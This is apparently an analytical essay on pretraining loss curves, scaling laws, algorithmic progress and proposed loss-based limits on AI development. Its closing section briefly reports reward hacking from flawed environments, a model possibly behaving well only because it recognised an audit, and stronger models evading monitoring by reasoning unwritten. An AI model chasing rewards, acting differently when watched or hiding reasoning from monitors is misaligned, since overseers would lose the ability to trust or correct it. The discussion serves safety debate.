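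The later models are consistent with the same explanation. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves time for OpenAI to fix its problems, apply the saved-up research and make a few larger runs, possibly overlapping, with compute it already had. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but considers it the null hypothesis and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of the report.

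On METR's steeper line, the loss would have fallen from roughly 0.90 in February to 0.78 in mid-November. With the 2020 exponent, that drop takes about 17 times the compute, an enormous increase for nine months. But if a company's compute had been growing fourfold a year and its base models had not kept pace, it would have built up a 16-fold reserve in two years, nearly enough for such a drop.

OpenAI's loss fell by 0.21 over about four years, from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.78. On the 2020 curve, that drop corresponds to about 120 times the compute, or 3.3 times a year, which is no faster than the fourfold annual growth that Kim and colleagues cite. On average, then, the loss fell at about the rate that ordinary scaling would have produced, though it fell more slowly than that in the middle of the period and faster at the end.

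This depends on the assumed curve, especially its floor. With an invented floor of 0.5 and the exponent implied by the refitted 2022 formula, the same four-year fall takes about 23 times the compute. With a floor of 0.7, it takes more than a thousand times. Fourfold yearly growth would not supply that much in four years, so better methods or data would have to make up the difference. The catch-up explanation therefore looks plausible if the floor for OpenAI's code is well below 0.7, and less plausible otherwise.

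Catching up also can't explain Anthropic's record. Its loss seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026 too, although nobody reports a two-year stall in its pretraining and METR found no flat stretch in its curve. It is more plausible that the whole field sped up modestly and OpenAI made an additional one-time jump.

A stalled company can only catch up once, so the coming year should help to settle this. At the whole record's average rate of 0.05 a year, the loss would take a little over a year to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. At METR's recent rate, it would take less than five months. Pachocki expects OpenAI to reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate well into 2027, gw's null hypothesis will be hard to defend.

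### Diminishing returns in the flat stretch

OpenAI's released base models barely improved at prediction for almost three years, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that sense, the slowdown described in 2024 news reports was real, but it does not show whether returns to scale diminished.

A *bend* means a loss higher than the scaling law predicts for a given amount of compute, so it can't be identified without knowing the compute. The chart does rule out the popular idea that models with losses near 0.9 had come close to the limit of predictability, because later models reached losses below 0.8 on the same code. This holds even if Ord is right that some of the fall came from training on more code, unless copies of the code being predicted had leaked into the training data. The old recipe and mixture of text may still have had their own floor near 0.9, since a fitted floor includes whatever models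 can't learn from the training text.

GPT-4.5 is the best evidence against a bend in the scaling curve during those years. It was the only attempt in that period at a much larger base model, and its loss was clearly lower than that of other models of the time. However, OpenAI has not published how much lower the loss should have been.

The case for a data bottleneck is somewhat better, but the evidence comes from outside the chart. The Information reported a shortage of good text, and the GPT-4.5 team said that data had become the harder problem. A company short of text gains less from a larger model until it finds more text or a way to train more effectively on the text it has. But if gw is right that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining at all, lack of scale explains why the released models stayed flat, without a data shortage.

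The remaining explanation is the rising price of further improvement, which applies on any power law, whether or not the curve is flat over time. It probably influenced OpenAI's choices. A model trained with several times more compute improved the loss only modestly and was so expensive to run that the company withdrew it within five months. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers, offered larger gains for less money. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places an acceleration in its index of finished models' capabilities in 2024, in the middle of the period when OpenAI's base models were not improving, and links it to this kind of training. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the speed-up was specific to OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's came about a year later.

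Even after the fall in 2026, each further cut in loss takes a larger increase in compute. On the 2020 curve, getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the compute. Another cut of the same size, to 0.61, would take a further increase of about 80 times, and more if the loss has a floor.

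## Separating scale from better methods and data

Those multiples of compute would apply if OpenAI had kept GPT-4's recipe and training text and only trained larger models, but it did not. A scaling law describes one recipe used on one corpus. A better optimizer or a better-filtered corpus lowers the loss at every scale.

### Reading a multiplier off two curves

Researchers express an improvement in methods or data as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one's loss. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less training compute for the same capability, through better algorithms or data, and calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

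Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a natural way to measure a multiplier, with made-up numbers:

1. In 2026 a company trains a model with its new recipe and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and measures how good it is.
2. On the scaling curve for its 2025 recipe, it finds the compute that would give an equally good model, say 10²⁶ operations.
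3. It divides the two and gets a multiplier of about 3.3.

On a chart with logarithmic axes, the multiplier is the horizontal distance between the two curves. The vertical distance is much smaller because the curves are shallow. At the 2020 exponent of 0.050, a multiplier of 3.3 lowers the loss by less than 6 percent. If the new model beats every model the company trained with the old recipe, the old curve has to be extended past its last measured point, and the multiplier is only as reliable as that extrapolation.

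Loss can fall faster even as the gain from added compute shrinks, because methods and data improve too. Suppose a company on the 2020 curve quadruples its compute one year and finds better methods and data worth another factor of 3 in compute. Its loss falls by 11.7 percent. The next year it only doubles its compute, but its improvements are worth a factor of 10, and the loss falls by 13.9 percent. Extra compute alone would have cut the loss by 6.7 percent in the first year and 3.4 percent in the second. Anyone who saw only the losses would think that scaling was working better in the second year.

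### Old recipes on new text

Separating the effects of recipe and data requires training models with old recipes on new text and with new recipes on old text. Patel and Han (2026) did this for 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year, they took one openly published recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public corpus, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to. The newest, such as UltraFineWeb, contain pages from scrapes of the whole web that a trained classifier picked as most likely to improve a model.

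At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements in data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of improvements in recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, since the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores. A new recipe therefore didn't need new data to work. If the two multipliers can be multiplied, the combined gain equals 44 times the compute, or about 1.9 times a year.

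Patel and Han compared these models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use loss, because that requires a common test text, and any test text favors models trained on something similar. For example, Reddit-linked pages would favor the 2019 corpus, while filtered educational pages would favor a recent one. Benchmark scores are noisier than losses, so they repeated runs with different random starting points. The benchmarks may also introduce a bias. If the people who built the recent corpora chose their filters by looking at scores on this kind of test, some of the 12.0 reflects a better match to the test.

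The runs were also tiny. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute, and Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds at that scale. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, while a large one may be able to absorb mediocre text and still pick out what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which forces a developer to repeat it, with the costs that the repetition experiments found. Patel and Han also think that better recipes have been valuable mainly for keeping large runs from failing, rather than for efficiency. Large runs tend to break because the numerical adjustments to the parameters explode or vanish, or because the model no longer fits in memory. Much research on architectures has gone into preventing these failures, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ operations is too small to show the benefit.

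The advantage of recent data over 2019 data may well be larger at commercial scale, where training needs far more text, even if the advantage of careful filtering is smaller. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations should train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. A shortage of text therefore probably contributed little to the 12.0, which mostly measures quality. At GPT-3's compute, the same rule requires a trillion tokens, or more than 110 passes over OpenWebText, and the 2019 corpus would give very poor results. Patel and Han did not test text generated by models.

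### Estimates of yearly progress

The best-known estimate for earlier years comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses the log-perplexity, date and training compute of 231 language models to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given loss fell. It finds that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year and 22,000 in total.

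The later models among those 231 were usually larger as well as better built, so a statistical method can attribute some of the gains from scale to better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this bias may cut the estimated total gain from better methods by about a factor of ten. Spread over a decade, that correction would lower the yearly gain only from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.2.

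More recent estimates are higher, but they mostly measure ability rather than loss. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year by placing models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of ability. That scale also reflects training after pretraining. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives separate guesses of about 4.5-fold a year for tasks people care about, such as writing software, and somewhat under threefold for loss alone, partly because developers were focusing less on pretraining loss. The sixfold estimate therefore does not suit a loss curve.

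The choice of starting point matters as much as the choice of measure. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a far higher figure, but a commenter there objects that it depends on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the starting model is inefficient, the next model to match it will look like an enormous advance.

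### Improvements that need scale

So far a multiplier has been one number, which is right only if the old and new curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the gap between them widens with scale. For reducible losses that fall with exponent *a* under the old recipe and *b* under the new one, the multiplier grows with the new recipe's compute *C* as

multiplier ∝ *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1).

If loss falls as a power of compute under both an old and a new training method, the new method's advantage can be measured by how many times more compute the old one needs to reach the same loss. This multiplier stays constant as compute grows if the two exponents are equal. With made-up exponents of 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, the multiplier grows as the new method's compute to the power 0.25, so every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 5.6.

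Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences by training small models, with up to 29 million parameters. They began with changes that developers had made to transformers since 2017, such as new ways of encoding word positions. Most of these changes gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, gave a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Estimates that combine the gains from a list of published improvements are likely to be too high for the same reason.

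The post-2017 changes barely affected the slope, which agrees with what Hestness and colleagues saw when they swapped one recurrent network for another. The move from LSTMs to transformers did change it. After subtracting a loss floor of 1.9, Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Given their reported exponent of 0.093 for transformers, these ratios imply an exponent of about 0.067 for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage would then grow about 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute.

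They extended the lines to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² operations, and divided up the total gain since the LSTM:

| Change | Compute multiplier in 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| The 2020 split between model size and data to the 2022 split | 3.7 |
| Everything that doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Together | about 3,360 |

The first two rows depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. The total would still have to be 6.5 times larger to reach 22,000, and data selection or better tokenizers might explain the difference.

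That is a long extrapolation, since the fits start at 10¹⁶ operations, a million times lower. If the LSTM exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, the transformer's advantage would grow 100-fold over that range instead of 250-fold. The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that nobody has put comparable effort into LSTMs. It seems fairly safe to say that the advantage widens with scale, which fits the weakness of LSTMs on long passages in the 2020 experiments, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

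If this is right, a rate of improvement in methods is misleading unless it specifies the scale and the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, trained with more compute every year. Compared with ordinary transformers, their multiplier stays at about 2. Compared with LSTMs, it grows by about 63 percent a year, even though neither method changes. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges a similar limitation in its use of "effective compute", which reduces all progress to a single dimension.

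Davidson worries about the same distortion in companies' own estimates. In his example, a company that discovers a method and then trains a bigger model with it will credit the method with a gain that partly came from the extra compute. The remedy is to also train the 2026 recipe at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations. If the old recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the multiplier is 2.5, not 3.3. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months and that the distortion is small because compute doesn't grow much in that time. He has no company data to check this.

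Small experiments, including the grid of recipes and corpora, will miss improvements that grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that gives a 2-fold gain at 10¹⁵ operations and a 1,000-fold gain at 10²⁵, and a researcher with a small budget might well discard it. Scale and method are then no longer separate causes, because a company short of compute would also lose part of the gain from its better methods.

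### Kaplan on Anthropic's compute

In a December 2026 post containing Anthropic's loss curve, Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Outsiders had generally assumed that they took more. The 10²⁶ limit includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

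He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use it for experiments, generating text and reinforcement learning. These views are compatible because better methods come from experiments, which use compute that isn't counted in the figure for the final run.

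This is the most direct evidence so far that scale did not drive the recent gains, and it comes from someone who can see the numbers. It is still thin, because Anthropic has not published the compute of each model or any multiplier. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, thinks the largest Claude models probably exceeded the limit. The claim doesn't cover OpenAI, where gw's account of a company catching up on delayed scaling could still be right.

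### What a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is worth

OpenAI's record allows a worked illustration. On a curve with exponent *a* and floor *E*, the old recipe needs

((0.91 − *E*) / (0.76 − *E*))^(1/*a*)

times GPT-4's compute to bring the loss from 0.91 to 0.76. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, this is 1.197 to the power 20, or about 37. If OpenAI had actually increased its compute tenfold, better methods and data would have supplied the remaining factor of 3.7. If its compute had stayed the same, they would have supplied all 37.

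The 37 itself depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. The table uses the 2020 exponent, the one from Gundlach and colleagues and the one implied by the formula DeepMind published in 2022, with invented floors:

| Floor | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.093 | Exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 280 | 21 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 130 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 76 billion | 710,000 | 3,400 |

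The exponent of 0.05 comes from a fit without a floor and the other two from fits with one, so the bottom left and top right cells of the table combine incompatible numbers. In the top right cell, a tenfold increase in compute would even mean that OpenAI's methods had become three times worse since GPT-4. Small errors in the losses also matter, since changing either loss by 0.01 moves the 37 to somewhere between 28 and 48.

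GPT-4.5 offers a rough check on which curve applies. 机器之心 gives its loss on OpenAI's code as 0.876, only about 4 percent below GPT-4's. The 2020 curve predicts an 11 percent drop for the tenfold increase in effective compute that GPT-4.5's team aimed for. If the team hit that target, the curve on this code has a slope of about 0.017, and going from 0.91 to 0.76 along it would take about 50,000 times the compute. No company could have added that much, so better methods and data, including a larger share of code in the training text, would have to account for most of the fall. If the run reached only three times GPT-4's effective compute, the same fall would take about 180 times the compute. An uncorrected change of tokenizer would also make GPT-4.5's gain look smaller than it was.

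These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what OpenAI did, because outsiders don't know the curve for its code or the compute used to train either model. OpenAI could settle much of this with little compute. It already has a scaling curve for GPT-4's recipe, so it could train its current recipe at the same small scales and measure the gap.

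## What a lower perplexity buys in ability

Whether cutting loss from 0.91 to 0.76 was worth OpenAI's effort depends on what a model can do at 0.76 that GPT-4 could not do at 0.91. Each equal cut in loss takes more resources than the last, but returns in usefulness could hold steady or grow if later cuts add more ability than earlier ones.

A drop in average loss doesn't by itself show which abilities a model has gained. Suppose that one token in every hundred depends on hard reasoning, and a better model raises its probability for those tokens from 1 percent to 90 percent. The loss on each falls by ln 90, or 4.5, so the average loss falls by 0.045. Another model could get the same reduction without learning any of the hard reasoning, by making every token about 4.6 percent more probable (52.3 percent instead of 50, for example). If the hard tokens came up only once in 10,000, the same improvement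 on them would lower the average by 0.00045, far less than the 0.02 by which repeated runs of one model differed in the 2020 experiments.

### Benchmark scores as a function of loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, measured the connection directly. They trained 104 transformers with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. For each model they recorded the loss on held-out web pages and the average error on 17 benchmarks, which range from school science questions to simple algorithms. Among models trained on the same text, the average error followed

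error = *ε* − *k* × e^(−*γL*),

where *L* is the loss and *ε*, *k* and *γ* are fitted constants. Because e^*L* is the perplexity, this is a power law in perplexity, subtracted from a ceiling.

The shape of this formula matters more here than its constants. The lower the loss already is, the more a further cut reduces the error. The table uses invented constants (*ε* = 0.9, *k* = 3, *γ* = 0.7) and the 2020 compute exponent of 0.050:

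| Loss | Compute | Error | Error removed per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 64% | |
| 3.0 | 22 | 53% | 8 points |
| 2.5 | 840 | 38% | 10 points |
| 2.0 | 73,000 | 16% | 11 points |

The three successive 0.5 cuts in loss take 22, 38 and 87 times more compute, yet each tenfold increase in compute removes more error than the last. This can't continue for long because the invented curve reaches zero error at a loss of about 1.7. If the loss had a floor, the gains would shrink sooner.

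To test the formula, Gadre and colleagues fitted it to six small runs and predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took more than 20 times the compute. The prediction was within one percentage point. Scores on individual benchmarks were harder to predict. The team had picked the 17 benchmarks from 46 by requiring that a model with 154 million parameters score at least 10 points above chance. That rule removes every test on which small models can only guess, so the smooth curve does not show what happens on those tests.

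Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained 31 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and nearly the same training recipe. Three of them, each a different size, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and were tested about every 43 billion tokens. Plotted against loss, the scores of all three fell on one curve per task. If their losses matched, a large model early in training did as well as a small model late in training. The other 28 models, which trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, followed the same curves, as did most of the points the team read off Meta's published LLaMA charts.

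This result makes loss a better guide to ability than model size or compute. It also means that a developer can overtrain a small model to save on running costs without lowering these scores, provided it reaches the same loss as the larger model. Both points hold only if the text mixture stays fixed. Du and colleagues measured loss on their own training mixture, so companies with different mixtures can't use the same curve to infer ability from loss, and neither can one company that adds more code every year.

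### The dispute over sudden abilities

On eight of the 12 tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. In 2022 Wei and colleagues had called abilities that large models have and small ones lack "emergent", which started an argument about whether such abilities really arrive suddenly.

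In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1 percent of the problems. At 70 percent per step it solves 3 percent, at 90 percent it solves 35 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 90 percent. The skill improves smoothly, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The jump should disappear under a metric that gives partial credit.

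Du and colleagues tested this on the two sets of exam questions with two smoother measures, the probability the model gave the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities for all the options. Both began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score also improved somewhat before that point, but that can happen just because the model spreads its guesses more evenly. So the scoring rule doesn't explain the threshold on these exams. They did not repeat the check on the math problems, where an answer takes many steps and the scoring explanation is most plausible.

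*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a much smaller study, found a similar pattern. It trained models of several sizes on a toy task, recalling and continuing a sequence seen earlier. Larger models learned the skills after fewer examples, but nearly all sizes learned a given skill at about the same loss, around 0.065 for one and a little over 0.1 for another. The smallest model was an exception for one skill. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a possible mechanism, in which the parts of a network that memorize compete with the parts that generalize until the generalizing parts dominate.

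The two sides are closer than they sound. Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat and then climb gradually rather than leap, and Schaeffer's argument still explains many of the leaps. But the change from flat to climbing is enough to make forecasting unreliable. Anyone who extrapolated exam scores only from models with losses above 2.2 would have predicted no progress, however good their forecast of the loss was.

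### OpenAI's thresholds

Pachocki says that a base model at a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's chart began to produce major mathematical results, and that further transformative abilities should be expected at about 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心 gives the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, as 0.761 and that of the unreleased November model as 0.732. OpenAI has therefore covered between a third and a half of the distance from Astra's loss to the 0.68 to 0.70 range. The full step from 0.76 would raise the typical probability of the correct token only from 47 percent to 50 or 51 percent.

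Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss on the chart, as Don't Worry About the Vase reports. That claim is hard to prove, but the experiments support it. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. Gadre and colleagues could forecast benchmark errors because small models already scored above chance on those benchmarks. Nobody had comparable scores for groundbreaking mathematics, because earlier models had not produced any such work. The threshold of 2.2 for exam questions likewise became known only after models had crossed it.

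The figure of 0.76 is also a single observation, and the mathematics came from a finished model whose abilities partly depended on training after pretraining. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore better treated as a well-placed insider's expectation than as a point on a fitted curve, though it may still turn out right. Pachocki recognizes part of the problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that the post on OpenAI's losses lists, among other difficulties, that loss is detached from evaluations one could act on and that nobody knows where its floor is.

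### More ability at the same loss

Finished models can also differ greatly in ability when their base models predict text equally well. The usual example compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that works through a problem at length before it answers. Their widely quoted scores, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, though people often attribute them to Epoch AI, whose own figures are nearly the same. Epoch's scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

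| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on one version of the index and 18 higher on the other, with practically no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but scored well below o1 and o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, while their scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Epoch's index rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's loss barely changed.

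Most of the explanation is reinforcement learning, which for problems with checkable answers works roughly like this:

1. The model writes many attempts at a problem, such as a math question or a program that has to pass a set of tests.
2. A computer program checks each attempt and gives it a reward.
3. Training adjusts the parameters so that the steps in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less so.

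If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning can make it succeed much more often, but there is nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. A better base model therefore gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge, later training as letting the model access it, and the software around the model as letting the model apply it.

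Loss doesn't capture any of this because companies measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. Measuring it afterward wouldn't help much, because it reflects only how well a model predicts the next token of a text somebody else wrote, given the correct earlier tokens. To solve a problem, a model has to build on its own earlier tokens, notice its own mistakes and choose among approaches, sometimes over thousands of tokens. Training for those skills may even make it worse at predicting ordinary text.

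Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a one-time jump on three of four measures of ability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it has little data from before reasoning models. Several changes arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer, so the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 measures their joint effect.

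The loss still matters. GPT-4.5 scored 9 or 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower and without long reasoning. Some of that gain probably came from nine months of improvements in post-training, since Claude Sonnet gained as much with no change in loss. How much pretraining contributed is therefore uncertain. Measuring it would require giving several base models identical post-training. Companies could do this, but outsiders can only compare products that differ in many ways at once.

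### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the losses to support a proposal that developers agree on shared limits for perplexity and some other measures, and that no company go past a limit until researchers had met a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI systems. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it summarizes broad ability in one number, does not max out as benchmarks do, and can be measured before a company starts reinforcement learning, a stage that may be risky. It could also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for.

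Kaplan thinks loss reflects ability much better than total compute, the main existing yardstick. California's and New York's AI laws set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ training operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Kaplan praises loss as a research tool but finds three faults in it as the basis for a limit.

The first follows from the table above. For example, a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index.

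The second fault is that companies could get around the limit, even unintentionally. A developer can make a base model's loss look worse by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or letting the test text's format differ from the training text's. None of these changes has to harm the finished model, and customers don't buy a model for its low loss, so a worse loss wouldn't hurt sales. A company could look weak on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

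Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in the reward of even one can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence that strong base models behave better, Kaplan cites an automated audit of misaligned behavior in four models that went through later training at the same time. The scores, where lower is better, fell as the base models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

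That evidence is thin, as Kaplan concedes. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only because of the audit. But stronger base models could also be harder to monitor, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has found that its models can do a wider range of tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch.

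Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, defended the proposal two days before Kaplan's post and had already considered some of the same faults. They think auditors who read a company's training code and data would catch blatant gaming, and the standard could be amended as tricks came to light. They are less sure whether it would count as gaming if a company switched to a different training objective for its own reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Those evaluators could do some of this checking, so the second objection looks manageable if the companies keep that promise.

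They answer that the first fault makes a loss limit incomplete, not harmful. But they concede that today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build still smarter systems within the limit. Their answer also doesn't fully address Kaplan's third objection, since a limit that diverts effort into a riskier method could itself do harm.

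Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that piles up unused. While a limit holds, companies would keep discovering better training methods, as Lorica (2026) also notes when summarizing Anthropic's case in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. When the limit lifts, or somebody breaks it or steals the methods, the loss could quickly drop to where it would have been without the limit. If gw's account of OpenAI's 2026 jump is right, that jump was similar, with two years of stored-up research released at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in training methods too. Even without that, they favor the proposal, because a delay followed by a faster catch-up can still leave more time for safety work.

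Anthropic's counterproposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities. Pachocki had already proposed basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so the disagreement is largely about which measurement should trigger a stop. A capability index covers later training but, unlike loss, can't be measured until that training is under way.
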